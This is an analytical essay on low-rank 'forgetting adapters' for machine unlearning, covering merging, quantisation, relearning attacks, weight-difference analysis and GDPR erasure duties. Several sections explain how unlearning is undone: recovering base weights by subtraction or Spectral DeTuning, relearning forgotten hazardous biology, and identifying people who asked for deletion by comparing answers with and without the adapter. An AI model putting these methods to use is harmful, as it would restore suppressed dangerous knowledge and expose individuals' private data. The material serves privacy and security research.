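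In one test, Zhong and colleagues removed a participant whose labels an attacker had falsified. The model was a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. After the removal, its accuracy was 67 per cent on the remaining data and 5 per cent on the forgotten data, compared with 71 and 4 per cent for a retrained model. Each participant exchanged about 2 per cent as much data with the server as in retraining.

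The main results for FUSED don't include the model's accuracy after the adapters are removed. Recovery should be exact if the server has kept the original model, which it has to do because FUSED's last step merges the adapters into the weights.

Reversibility also lets a company give different users different access. It could attach an adapter that suppresses dangerous biology for the public and leave it off for vetted laboratories, with only one copy of the base model in memory. But if the adapter failed to load, everyone would get full access, because the base model is unrestricted. AE Studio's GRAM has a safer default, because nobody gets the dangerous knowledge if its module fails to load.

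### Binding the adapter to the model

A developer could try to make the adapter hard to remove by damaging the base and putting the repair in the adapter. Let R be a low-rank matrix that ruins the model when added to the weights W. The developer publishes W + R as the base, with an adapter equal to BA − R. Together they give W + BA, the unlearned model.

For example, suppose each matrix is a single number, with W = 5, BA = −0.5 and R = 4. The base file then contains 9 and the adapter −4.5, and the sum is 4.5. Detaching the adapter leaves a broken model with a weight of 9. To recover the original 5, a holder would have to know how much of the −4.5 is repair. LoKU alters the base in a similar way, but Cha and colleagues did this to improve training, not to prevent detachment.

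With real matrices, if R is much larger than BA, R's components may stand out in a singular value decomposition of the adapter. The holder could then attach only those components, which would repair the model without making it forget. A short fine-tuning run might also repair the damage.

The design also gives up the main advantages of an adapter. W + R is a new full-size file, and the adapter doesn't work with models derived from the original W. Anyone who already has W can ignore both files. A developer willing to publish a new full-size file could merge the forgetting adapter and publish W + BA. Damaging the base makes sense mainly for a developer who has never released W and expects frequent deletions, since each update would need only a new small adapter.

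A packager could also put the base model and the adapter in one file, or write a loader that runs the base model only with the adapter. This would prevent most accidental losses of the adapter, but it wouldn't stop anyone who wants the original model, since they can rewrite the loader on their own computer. Secure hardware could make deliberate removal harder by decrypting the weights only inside a chip that always applies the adapter, but this wouldn't help with weights that are already public.

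Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these designs for forgetting adapters. For a damaged base, a good test would give attackers both files and measure how much data and computation they need to recover the forget set, compared with attackers who have only the merged model.

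## Merging the adapter into the weights, and what its file reveals

A developer worried that users will detach the forgetting adapter can merge it into the original weights W and publish only the sum, W + BA. This helps only if W is hard to obtain. Even then, other files the developer publishes can reveal W.

### Subtracting a public adapter

Suppose a developer replaces W on a hub with the merged model and also publishes the adapter, so that owners of existing fine-tunes can load it. Anyone who downloads both files can compute

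(W + BA) − BA = W.

Merging rounds each sum to the storage format, but subtracting the adapter and rounding again usually recovers the original weight, because W was already in that format. For example, suppose the format stores only multiples of 0.01, a weight is 0.02 and the adapter adds 0.013. The sum, 0.033, becomes 0.03 in the merged file. Subtracting 0.013 gives 0.017, which rounds back to 0.02.

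The developer therefore has to choose between hiding W and sending the adapter to descendants. Merging doesn't hide the adapter from people who have W, because they can subtract W from the merged model and split the difference into two thin matrices with a singular value decomposition.

### Recovering W from several merged releases

Keeping every adapter private may not be enough to keep W hidden if the developer publishes several models built from it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) describes Spectral DeTuning, an attack that needs only the merged models and works without training data or running the models.

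Each release equals W plus its own low-rank update Mᵢ. The attacker looks for one matrix that leaves only a low-rank remainder when subtracted from each release, starting with the average of the releases as the estimate of W. The attack then repeats two steps:

1. Subtract the estimate from each release and keep only the r largest components of the difference, where r is the adapter's rank. This is the estimate of Mᵢ.
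2. Subtract each Mᵢ from its release and average the results to get a better estimate of W.

For example, suppose W is a 3 × 3 matrix with 5s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each of three releases lowers a different 5 to 3. Their average has 4.33 in each diagonal position. The first release differs from the average by −1.33 in one position and 0.67 in the other two. Removing the largest component, −1.33, raises that release's 3 to 4.33. Doing the same for the other two releases gives a new average of (4.33 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 4.78 in each diagonal position. Repeating the process gives 4.93, and the values approach 5.

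The attacker doesn't have to know the adapters' ranks. The difference between two releases has a rank no larger than the sum of their adapters' ranks. Comparing every pair of releases gave the correct ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations that Horwitz et al. tried.

The attack recovered Stable Diffusion 1.5 from five copies, each merged with a different public adapter from Civitai. The recovered model's images differed from the original model's by 0.009 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance on which identical images score 0. The fine-tuned models' images differed by 0.514, and averaging the five models reduced the difference only to 0.482. On the language model Mistral-7B, the attack used 12 releases to undo one kind of fine-tuning and 8 to undo training on human preferences. It can process a model of that size in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. Horwitz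 and colleagues know of no defence.

Nobody seems to have tried the attack on unlearning releases, so its success there is an inference. The releases would fit the attack's set-up if a developer trained a new adapter from W after each batch of deletion requests and published each merged result. If each release instead built on the previous one, all of them would contain the first deletion, and the attacker could not separate that deletion from W. In the example, if all three releases also changed the same off-diagonal zero to 2, the attack would recover 2 in that position instead of 0.

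Building on the previous release therefore looks safer, but it makes a mistaken deletion harder to reverse. A developer who publishes chat, coding and other versions of one model can likewise merge the forgetting adapter first and make every version from the merged model.

### Rounding a merged model to fewer bits

An attacker with only a single merged release has to find the unlearned knowledge in W + BA itself. Quantisation may accidentally restore some of it, because rounding can erase a small update.

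Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* that adapters help unlearning survive quantisation. Unlearning by full fine-tuning usually needs a very low learning rate, which spreads tiny changes over all the weights. An adapter can be trained at a higher rate, so its changes are larger and more likely to survive rounding. They tested this on Llama-2-7B with the two MUSE forget sets (BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels), merging each adapter before quantising.

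The table gives their scores for the novels, first at full precision and then at four bits. GA+KLR combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. NPO+GDR combines ordinary training on the retain set with negative preference optimisation, a form of gradient ascent that weakens once a text is much less likely than it was in the original model.

| Method | Weights trained | Verbatim recall | Answers about the novels | Utility |
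|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.7 → 94.8 | 47.1 → 36.4 | 69.6 → 51.1 |
| GA+KLR | All | 0.0 → 0.0 | 34.6 → 23.6 | 62.1 → 44.1 |
| GA+KLR | Merged adapter | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 62.2 → 50.3 |
| NPO+GDR | All | 54.6 → 41.2 | 33.4 → 25.6 | 60.1 → 50.2 |
| NPO+GDR | Merged adapter | 22.7 → 20.3 | 36.6 → 36.6 | 59.7 → 58.1 |

The merged adapters kept more of their utility at four bits than the fully fine-tuned models did. But the table doesn't show the recovery of forgotten text that Abitante and colleagues set out to prevent, because rounding lowered the fully fine-tuned models' memory of the novels along with their other scores. Rounding also lowered the original model's utility. On the news articles, the adapter sometimes forgot less than full fine-tuning did. With NPO+GDR at full precision, verbatim recall fell from 56.9 before unlearning to 46.4 with the adapter and 26.9 with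 full fine-tuning.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, did find that forgotten knowledge returned, mainly when they rounded the adapter. They trained rank-16 adapters on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 10 per cent of TOFU's authors, then simulated storing the adapters' weights in four bits. Accuracy on the deleted authors rose from 2.8 to 26.2 per cent for gradient ascent and from 0.8 to 15.1 per cent for gradient difference, while accuracy on the retained authors hardly changed. When they merged the adapters and quantised the whole model, the knowledge did not return at four bits, but it partly returned at eight bits for the same two methods.

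Khan and Sohel's simulation of rounding to eight bits gave an accuracy of exactly zero on the deleted authors for every method, including four that had failed to forget and had scored between 57 and 64 per cent before rounding. They call eight-bit rounding harmless, but harmless rounding would not have changed those four scores. The simulation probably damaged the model, so the four-bit figures also need checking. Their proposed remedy trains the adapter to keep forgetting after rounding. It passed their test at every precision, but only by reducing accuracy on the retained authors to about 4.5 per cent.

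*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a better trade-off from a similar idea. Its method trains the model towards weights in a wide region where the forgetting holds, so that a small rounding error doesn't move them out of that region. Under AWQ and GPTQ, two common ways of quantising to four bits, less of the forgotten knowledge came back, and the model kept about as much of the retain set as the full-precision baselines.

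### Relearning from one merged release

Relearning is a stronger attack because the attacker chooses how to change the weights. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) limits the attacker to five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, with at most 500 training steps. The attacker trains a rank-16 adapter on the same matrices that the unlearning changed. Applying the same limits to every model allows unlearning methods to be ranked, but a longer attack on more documents would recover more from all of them.

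In Khan and Sohel's tests, 50 steps of fine-tuning on related data raised the gradient-ascent adapter's accuracy on the deleted authors from 2.8 to 43.6 per cent. Methods that had failed to forget scored about 60 per cent, so the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Attackers can also use low-rank adapters to undo unlearning that changed all of a model's weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* finds that LoRA recovers the forgotten material faster and more effectively than full fine-tuning does. The sentence structure of the relearning text mattered more than its topic, so a company that lets customers fine-tune its model can't prevent relearning just by rejecting training data that mentions the forgotten subject.

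Forgotten answers can sometimes be recovered without training. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) found which words in a question had most influenced the original model's correct answer, then added an instruction to focus on them. Averaged over six full-weight unlearning methods, this recovered 51.2 per cent of the forgotten answers about the MUSE news articles and 30.7 per cent of those about the novels, compared with 33.8 and 15.3 per cent for a baseline attack. This method of finding the words requires access to the original model, but an attacker could often guess them in a short question.

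*Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can recover an unlearned concept in an image generator from a handful of pictures. The attacker runs the generator's denoising backwards on each picture to find the noise that would produce it, blends pairs of the resulting representations to make more training examples, and trains a LoRA adapter on the enlarged set. The table shows how often a detector found nudity in images made from a set of risky prompts, as a percentage of the rate for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

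| Method | What it changes | After unlearning | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | The generator's weights | 20.4% | 68.3% |
| SPM | Rank-one adapters | 54.9% | 81.0% |
| MACE | LoRA modules, trained with image masks | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| SalUn | The weights most relevant to the concept | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| EraseDiff | The generator's weights | 0.0% | 7.0% |

The low-rank methods were neither unusually resistant nor unusually vulnerable to the attack. SPM ended highest, but it had removed the least, and ESD regained more points. EraseDiff resisted the attack well partly because it had ruined the generator, whose FID on ordinary prompts was 233, compared with 17 for the original model. Polowczyk and colleagues describe quick recovery as short-term forgetting, where the concept is hidden but not replaced, and slow recovery as long-term forgetting.

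### Whether low rank makes forgetting easier to undo

An adapter can change each matrix in only a few directions, but the evidence mostly suggests that this doesn't make its effect easier for an attacker to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks of 8, 16, 32 and 64, using four unlearning losses. In every case, the changes were vulnerable in the strongest components of the model's activations, which relearning readily restores. Liu and colleagues report that LUNE resisted adversarial questions better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, though they tested attacks on the model's outputs and not relearning.

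Which layers the adapter changes may matter more than its rank. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) suggests that RMU is weak against relearning because it edits only part of the model, while an attacker can change all of it. A forgetting adapter attached to a few layers has the same weakness. The paper's defence, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the model so that forgetting survives small weight changes, and it made each unlearning method the paper compared more robust.

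A 2026 survey that shares the title *SoK* with the language-model survey states the general principle that a test of forgetting should cover nearby weights as well as the released ones. It also derives a bound on how much an attacker can recover by moving the weights a limited distance. The bound applies only to certified unlearning, which adds calibrated noise during training, so it doesn't cover ordinary forgetting adapters.

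In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) explain why relearning works and base a method on that explanation. They computed the principal components of the activations on the forget set, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. On hazardous biology, the strongest components corresponded to general words that the retain set also uses, such as "virus" and even "the", while weak components corresponded to specialised details.

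They then simulated an attacker who fine-tunes on the forget set. Of the part of the attacker's update that fell within the components they analysed, 34 per cent fell in the top 50. The same share of the unlearning update was between 33 and 41 per cent for four existing methods, but about 6 per cent for RepSelect. The four methods changed the same directions as the attack, so the attack could easily reverse their unlearning.

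RepSelect computes the gradient of the forget-set loss for each weight matrix and finds its 512 strongest components. It then multiplies each component by the ratio of the smallest of the 512 singular values to that component's own. For example, if there were three components with singular values of 10, 4 and 1, it would multiply them by 0.1, 0.25 and 1. It updates the weights once, using what remains. In a variant that Sondej and colleagues now recommend, the components come from the retain set and the method divides by the squared singular values, which resembles how K-FADE avoids directions that the retain set uses.

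In the test of RepSelect against five rival methods, each method was stopped at the same level of disturbance to ordinary text, then attacked by fine-tuning for ten passes on related data. The targets included hazardous biology, computer security and facts about real people from RWKU. The test excluded TOFU and MUSE, where the knowledge comes from fine-tuning. Across three models, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers after the attack was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best rival. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within 1 to 2 per cent of the original. The ratios are large partly because the attack had undone almost all of the rivals' forgetting, and a larger reduction doesn't mean that the answers are gone.

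RepSelect edits the weights. It uses a LoRA adapter only to bring out the unwanted knowledge while it computes the update, then discards the adapter. Packaging its result as a forgetting adapter might be difficult. After RepSelect shrinks the strongest components, what remains is probably spread over many weak ones, and a rank-16 adapter could hold only 16 components per matrix. So low rank may not cause the weakness to relearning, but it could prevent this fix from working in an adapter. Testing RepSelect's update compressed to several ranks would show whether it does.

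### Reading the subject from the file

Publishing an adapter also carries a risk, because the file contains the difference in weights between a model that knows something and one that doesn't. Researchers have developed several ways to find out what a model learned from fine-tuning, and most could in principle be used to find out what it was made to forget.

*Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts the base model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score, so the difference is negative for tokens that the base model favours more than the fine-tuned model does. With a forgetting adapter, the tokens with the most negative differences would tend to be the ones it suppresses. For example, if the base model would complete "The doctor struck off in Leeds was" with a particular surname and the adapter sharply lowers that surname's score, the surname appears at the bottom of a list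 ranked by difference.

Other methods analyze the weights directly. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the strongest singular vectors of the weight difference and measures how closely a new input's activations align with them, which shows whether the input relates to what the fine-tuning changed. An attacker could run a list of names through the model and look for the one that aligns most closely. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), the strongest directions of a fine-tuned image model's weight difference matched the training subject. After fine-tuning on a flower dataset, they corresponded to phrases such as "alpine flowers". *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an interpreter on 4,660 models, each fine-tuned on a different topic, and tests it on 100 other topics.

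None of these experiments used forgetting adapters, and their topics were broader than a single private person. Gated adapters can make such analysis unnecessary, because the gate must encode what it is meant to detect. SPM's gate compares each prompt with the name of the erased concept, so anyone who receives a working gate also receives the name.

If the base model is public, an attacker with a list of 10,000 names can ask about each one with the adapter attached and again without it. The attacker can identify the people who wanted information deleted by looking for the names where the answers change most, then get that information from the base model. This would work especially well against an adapter that teaches refusals.

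A merged release with a hidden W prevents this comparison, but the deletion can still be detected. Khan and Sohel ran a membership inference test, which tries to tell forgotten items from items the model never saw. Its AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random forgotten item above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.712 before unlearning and 0.000 after gradient ascent and after each of three other methods, because the forgotten items had become less likely than text the model had never seen. A score of 0.000 is as revealing as a perfect score, since an attacker can reverse the ranking to identify the forgotten items. Low-rank unlearning doesn't have to leak this much. On the Harry Potter novels, the merged GA+KLR adapter had a privacy score of −3.7, where 0 matches a retrained model, compared with −24.7 for full fine-tuning.

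### Reconstructing the deleted data

A weight update can reveal information about the data used to compute it. In a model that predicts a number as w·x, the gradient for one training example is a multiple of that example's input, x. If gradient ascent on a single example changes w from (1, 1) to (1.6, 1.2), the difference is (0.6, 0.2), so the deleted example's input must have been proportional to (3, 1). In a neural network, an attacker instead searches for an input whose gradient resembles the observed change.

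In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) study this attack on image classifiers. Their attacker has the weights from before and after unlearning and knows the algorithm and its settings. The weight change also contains gradients from the retain set, and searching for a match to the raw change worked poorly, so they filter it first. Directions from the retain set should be strong in both models, while those from the forgotten image should be strong only in the original. The attacker estimates both sets of directions from a small sample of training data, then removes from the weight change those that remain strong after unlearning.

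Researchers reconstructed 100 forgotten ImageNet pictures, one at a time, from a ResNet-18 classifier, giving the attacker each picture's label. The average PSNR, a measure of image fidelity, was 10.7 decibels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of about 0.29 per pixel, so the reconstructions were rough likenesses at best.

Membership inference was more successful. An attacker with both sets of weights reached an AUC between 0.64 and 0.94 across six unlearning methods. Images the classifier had memorised most strongly were at greater risk. For one method, SalUn, an attacker who saw only the outputs had an AUC of 0.57 over all the forgotten images but 0.91 for the most memorised 1 per cent. People may well ask for deletion because a model has memorised something about them, so their data could fall in the group at greatest risk.

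The defence, also called WARP, changes the weights in ways that leave the network's answers almost unchanged. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it does not change the output. WARP makes such changes during unlearning, choosing ones that shrink the forget set's gradients and move the weights further from the original. The weight difference then contains a large component unrelated to the deleted data. PSNR fell to 7.4 decibels, and the attacker's AUC fell for all six methods, though for the most exposed one only from 0.94 to 0.91. According to the abstract, WARP reduces the advantage of an attacker with both sets of weights by up to 92 per cent. The largest fall in AUC, from 0.659 to 0.533, removes 79 per cent of the margin above guessing.

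### When the update is low-rank and concerns one person

Maheri and colleagues call their attacker strong, but anyone who downloads a forgetting adapter for a public base model has the same access, because W is the model before unlearning and W + BA is the model after.

The low rank should make reconstruction harder. Because B starts at zero, the first training step changes only B, and in plain gradient descent the change is proportional to GAᵀ, where G is the full gradient for W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, GAᵀ has 65,536 numbers, while G has 16.8 million. For a single token, G is the product of an output gradient and the input activation. The attacker gets the direction of the output gradient, but only 16 combinations of the activation's 4,096 numbers. Hundreds of further steps, in which A also changes, make reconstruction harder still.

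But the developer repeats this in many matrices. Khan and Sohel's adapters had 13.6 million trained numbers, or about 27 megabytes at two bytes each, while a 300-word record about a person takes up about two kilobytes. The file is easily large enough to encode the record. It is unknown whether an attacker can extract it, because Maheri and colleagues tested neither adapters nor language models. Confirming a guess should be easier than reconstructing the text. An attacker with several candidate records could compute the update each would cause and see which best matches the file.

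An adapter file probably reveals more when the forget set is about one person, because every passage pushes the weights away from the same name and facts. In a large batch, the updates for hundreds of people overlap and obscure each other. A developer who trains a separate adapter for each request would give an attacker one file per person, and each file's release date would hint at when that person complained.

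Developers could combine many deletion requests in one adapter, or add invented people and volunteers to the forget set as decoys. An attacker who finds a suppressed name would then be less sure that its owner had asked for deletion. Decoys don't protect the content if the base model is public, since the attacker can still query the base model about each name. Adding noise to the adapter, as in differential privacy, could limit what it reveals about any one record, but would somewhat weaken forgetting or reduce utility.

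WARP's rescaling of neurons is a poor fit for adapters. It changes whole matrices, so the difference from W would no longer fit in a small low-rank file. Models derived from W would also keep the old scaling, so a correction computed for the rescaled weights wouldn't suit them. A company that runs the model on its own servers can avoid most of these risks by keeping both the adapter and W private.

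## Whether an adapter satisfies the right to erasure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The duty to erase it falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A forgetting adapter arguably doesn't fulfil this duty, though it looks like an easy way to comply.

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
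|---|---|
| A controller must erase personal data when it receives a valid request | Law: Article 17(1) of the GDPR |
| A model's weights can contain personal data | Official guidance, which one regulator has disputed |
| A detachable adapter leaves the weights as they were | The definition of such an adapter |
| Data that stay in the weights haven't been erased | Inference, with support from French guidance |

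Guidance shows how regulators are likely to act, but courts can disagree with it. It deals mainly with retraining, filters and unlearning in general, so the claims below about adapters are inferences unless they come directly from the GDPR's text.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national regulators, applied this definition to trained models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a model may have "absorbed" personal data in its parameters. It also concluded that a model counts as anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting training data about a person directly from the model and the risk of someone obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant.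 When assessing these risks, a regulator has to consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

A forgetting adapter makes personal data less likely to appear in a model's answers, but it doesn't make direct extraction from the model any harder, because anyone with the files can leave the adapter out. The EDPB notes that some added measures have this limitation, and it tells regulators to consider direct access to the model. A regulator might judge an internal model more leniently than a public one, since fewer people can attack it, but would still have to consider the risk of a leak.

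Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken the opposite view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024). The commissioner argued that software splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and that training records only how such tokens relate to one another. The EU's Court of Justice had treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or their property. The commissioner saw no such link in a model's parameters. On this view, storing a language model isn't processing personal data, and people can demand erasure only of the inputs and outputs of a system built on it.

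HmbBfDI also responded to experiments in which researchers extracted training data. It argued that information is personal only if someone can identify the person lawfully and without disproportionate effort. It said that extraction attacks take expertise, may break German law, and require the training data to confirm that a match is not a coincidence. One team estimated that its attack cost 200 dollars, but HmbBfDI objected that this covered only the queries, not the team's time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

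The argument from fragments seems too broad, since it would also apply to a text file, where no single letter identifies anyone. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form only a machine can read. The argument about effort is weak for deletion requests, because the person making the request knows the facts and can check the model's answers without the training data. The legal scholar Pesch (2025) adds in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that users can extract training data from a chatbot with a prompt as simple as "Who is…". Testing a forgetting adapter produces similar evidence, since the developer has to check that the base model gives the facts when the adapter is off.

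German officials have since moved towards the EDPB's view. Pesch reports second-hand, from two independent sources, that Hamburg's commissioner expressly gave up the earlier position at a 2025 court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. The federal commissioner (BfDI) took the EDPB's opinion as the starting point for its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). Two of the federal commissioner's staff, Bortnikov and Gosten, concluded in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (January 2026) that personal data can be extracted from large language models.

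VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, a law firm's commentary, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely people are to use such a prompt in a given application. The same weights could then contain personal data in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only transcribes voice messages. If a regulator accepted either this view or Hamburg's original one, an adapter that kept a person's details out of the answers could be enough, because the controller would not have to erase anything from the weights.

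### What counts as erasure

A person can demand erasure only on a ground listed in Article 17(1), for example that the controller no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent or successfully objected, or that the processing was unlawful. If a ground applies, the controller must erase the data without undue delay, unless an exception applies, such as those for freedom of expression and legal obligations.

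The regulation doesn't explain how data must be erased. According to the commentary in gdpr-info.eu's *Right to be Forgotten*, what matters is whether anyone can still discern the data without disproportionate effort, and overwriting the disk is one way to prevent that. This reading favours adapters as much as any could, because it depends on the result and leaves the method open. But a controller can detach an adapter with one command, so the adapter is like a database setting that hides someone's record from the search page while the record stays in the table.

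A defender of adapters could argue that neural networks aren't databases and that the law needs a new reading for them. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure and rectification in machine learning, cites scholars who argue for something like this. A new reading could help methods that edit the weights and leave a small residue of the data, but it is harder to extend to adapters because the controller keeps the original model in full.

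Graßhoff and colleagues take a similar view of filters and other measures that act while a model is running. They see little role for such measures, which don't erase anything from the model, except in emergencies when every other measure is disproportionate. Their survey also describes a dispute over how much a person can demand. Juliussen and colleagues argue that Article 17 supports a request for full retraining, because they consider retraining the only method with a proven guarantee. France's regulator, the CNIL, accepts that the cost of retraining can justify a refusal.

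Regulators can also act without a request from the person concerned. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, the EDPB says regulators may order the erasure of part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself, depending on what is proportionate. They may consider whether the developer can fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. A detachable adapter would be a poor answer to an order to delete the model, since it can't work without that model.

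### What the CNIL accepts when retraining costs too much

The CNIL has changed its advice on this point. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) asked controllers to consider retraining whenever it wasn't disproportionate, and offered no other way to deal with data inside a model. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) still calls retraining the most effective method but adds filters as a fallback, which it says address some of a model's effects "without deleting data from the model itself". This is the best official support for the last step of the argument, because the CNIL accepts filters as a substitute for erasure even though it recognises that the data stays in the model.

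A temporary alternative to retraining is attractive because the deadline for an erasure request can fall before the next retraining. A controller normally has one month to respond and can extend that by two more for complex or numerous requests. Someone who writes on 1 March should therefore have a response by 1 April, or by 1 June at the latest. If the developer retrains only once a year, in November, the CNIL allows it to use filters until then. An adapter could serve the same purpose, but the developer would have to drop it after retraining because it fits only the old weights.

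The controller's duty to act depends on the balance between the risk to the person and the cost to the controller. In one CNIL example, a developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request for removal from a language model that properly informs people about the functions of public figures, because retraining costs so much. In another, a model built for insurers reveals how much one person received in a claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL warns that if unlearning techniques improve, controllers will have to grant some requests they can refuse today. A developer able to train an adapter in a few hours would struggle to argue that every remedy is too expensive, even if the adapter falls short of erasure.

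Some adapters would fail the CNIL's conditions for filters. A filter has to be effective and robust, meaning that nobody can circumvent it. An adapter on a company's own server might pass after thorough testing, but one that users download and attach themselves can't. The CNIL would also rather a filter follow general rules against disclosing personal data than use a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. A controller that does use a blacklist should keep it secure and check whether it makes those people easier to identify. An adapter trained to forget one person amounts to a blacklist, and its file may reveal who that person is.

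Training the adapter also requires information about the person. Article 11 doesn't oblige a controller to collect extra data just to identify someone, but people can volunteer it. The CNIL suggests they could supply the prompts that make the model output their data. Those prompts could become part of the forget set, but the controller may use them only to handle the request. An operator who wanted to keep them to check at every start-up that the adapter is attached would have to justify this as part of handling the request.

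### Telling the other holders of the data

Two further duties concern copies that others hold. Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient about any rectification, erasure or restriction it has carried out, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Article 17(2) applies when the controller has made the data public and must erase them. It must then take reasonable steps, including technical measures, to tell other controllers that the person wants them to erase any links to the data and any copies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, adds that people can ask the controller who the recipients are.

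An adapter fits these duties better than it fits Article 17(1). The developer can't erase other people's copies, and the owner of a fine-tuned model rarely has the data or computing power to retrain it. If the notice comes with a small adapter, the owner can use it the same day. However, both articles only require the developer to pass on information, and don't require the developer to supply a remedy or the recipient to install one. A recipient who is also a controller has its own duty to erase under Article 17(1), and installing the adapter would meet that duty no better than it meets the developer's.

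Article 19 requires a controller to notify recipients of any erasure or restriction of processing it has carried out. A developer who has only trained an adapter may not have erased anything, so the duty might not arise unless the adapter counts as a restriction. Article 17(2) doesn't have this gap, because it depends on the obligation to erase and not on whether the developer has complied.

Finding the holders is the larger practical problem. The CNIL recommends that dataset distributors log downloads or use an interface that can track users, and that their licences oblige re-users to pass on the effects of each request. Developers could do the same for models, but Graßhoff and colleagues note that companies in a supply chain usually know nothing about participants more than one step away. They call the untraceable models built further along the chain "models in the dark". For a model on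 a public hub, posting a notice and an adapter on the base model's page may be all that is reasonable, though many owners of models derived from it will never see them.

### Hosted models, open models and downstream companies

A company might serve a model from its own computers and attach the adapter to every request. Because storage counts as processing under the GDPR, on the EDPB's view the company still processes the person's data for as long as it keeps W, whatever its customers see. Its best defence is that retraining is disproportionate and that the adapter works as a robust filter. In its announcement of new recommendations, the CNIL even proposes robust filters in the system around a model as a way to prevent the processing of personal data. To claim that an adapter prevents processing, the company would have to show that neither its staff nor an intruder could reasonably get answers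 from W without the adapter.

The company could strengthen its case by merging the adapter and destroying every copy of W. Nobody could then detach the adapter, and the question would become whether anyone can still extract the data from the merged weights, which the EDPB's test is designed to assess. The merged model may fail that test, because short relearning runs have recovered much of the forgotten material from several unlearned models. Still, a regulator could assess the merged model on evidence, whereas a company that keeps W has plainly kept the data.

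The developer of an open base model is in a worse position, because relying on an adapter means continuing to publish the weights that contain the data. The CNIL expects controllers to give users an updated model after retraining, to require its use by contract if necessary, and to encourage holders of earlier versions to delete or replace them. Publishing only an adapter would instead keep the earlier version in use.

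The developer could instead put the merged model on the hub, withdraw W, and send the adapter to owners of existing fine-tunes. Anyone with both the merged model and the adapter can subtract the adapter and recover W, but this adds little risk when thousands of people already have W. The GDPR also doesn't apply to individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes, which presumably includes many people who run a model at home.

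A company that downloads a model and uses it in its business can become a controller itself, with its own duty to respond to erasure requests. The EDPB expects such a company to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law. Under Hamburg's 2024 position, the developer's violations would not have affected the company. Pesch argues for a position in between, in which a company that fine-tunes a pretrained model should concentrate on the data it added, because using the model for particular tasks usually adds little to the risk of identifying people in the original training data. A forgetting adapter made for the base model doesn't cover the data the company added.

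The downstream company may also need a legal basis for using the model. Many companies rely on legitimate interests, which allow processing without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh the company's. The EDPB would count a developer's built-in filters in the company's favour if the company can't circumvent them. A detachable adapter doesn't fit that description because the company can remove it.

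Forgetting adapters fit more naturally among the voluntary safeguards for deployment that the EDPB lists elsewhere in the same assessment, which include "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data". A company could therefore cite a forgetting adapter as a measure that reduces the effect on people. But the EDPB also warns against confusing such safeguards with measures that the law already requires, so an adapter could help to justify running the model and still leave a valid erasure request unmet.

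### Rectification, restriction and objection

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. Suppose a model tells users that someone was convicted of fraud when she was only a witness at the trial. A developer could train an adapter on the correct answer, using LUNE's technique with true substitutes. If the false statement came from a web page in the training data, the weights would still hold it, so the objection to erasure by adapter applies again. If the model invented the conviction, there may be no stored record to correct, and changing the answer deals with most of the harm. An adapter would therefore be more useful for invented claims than for facts the model has memorised. The CNIL treats invented accusations as a reason for an objection, and Pesch argues that the data protection debate pays them too little attention.

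An adapter most closely matches restriction of processing under Article 18 of the GDPR, which lets the controller keep storing data but limits almost every other use. People can ask for restriction while the controller checks whether the data are accurate or considers an objection, and they can choose it over erasure when the processing was unlawful. With an adapter, the data stay in W but users can't get at them, and the GDPR's recitals list making data unavailable to users as one way to restrict processing. However, the server uses all of W to answer every question, so a strict regulator could say that the data are still in use.

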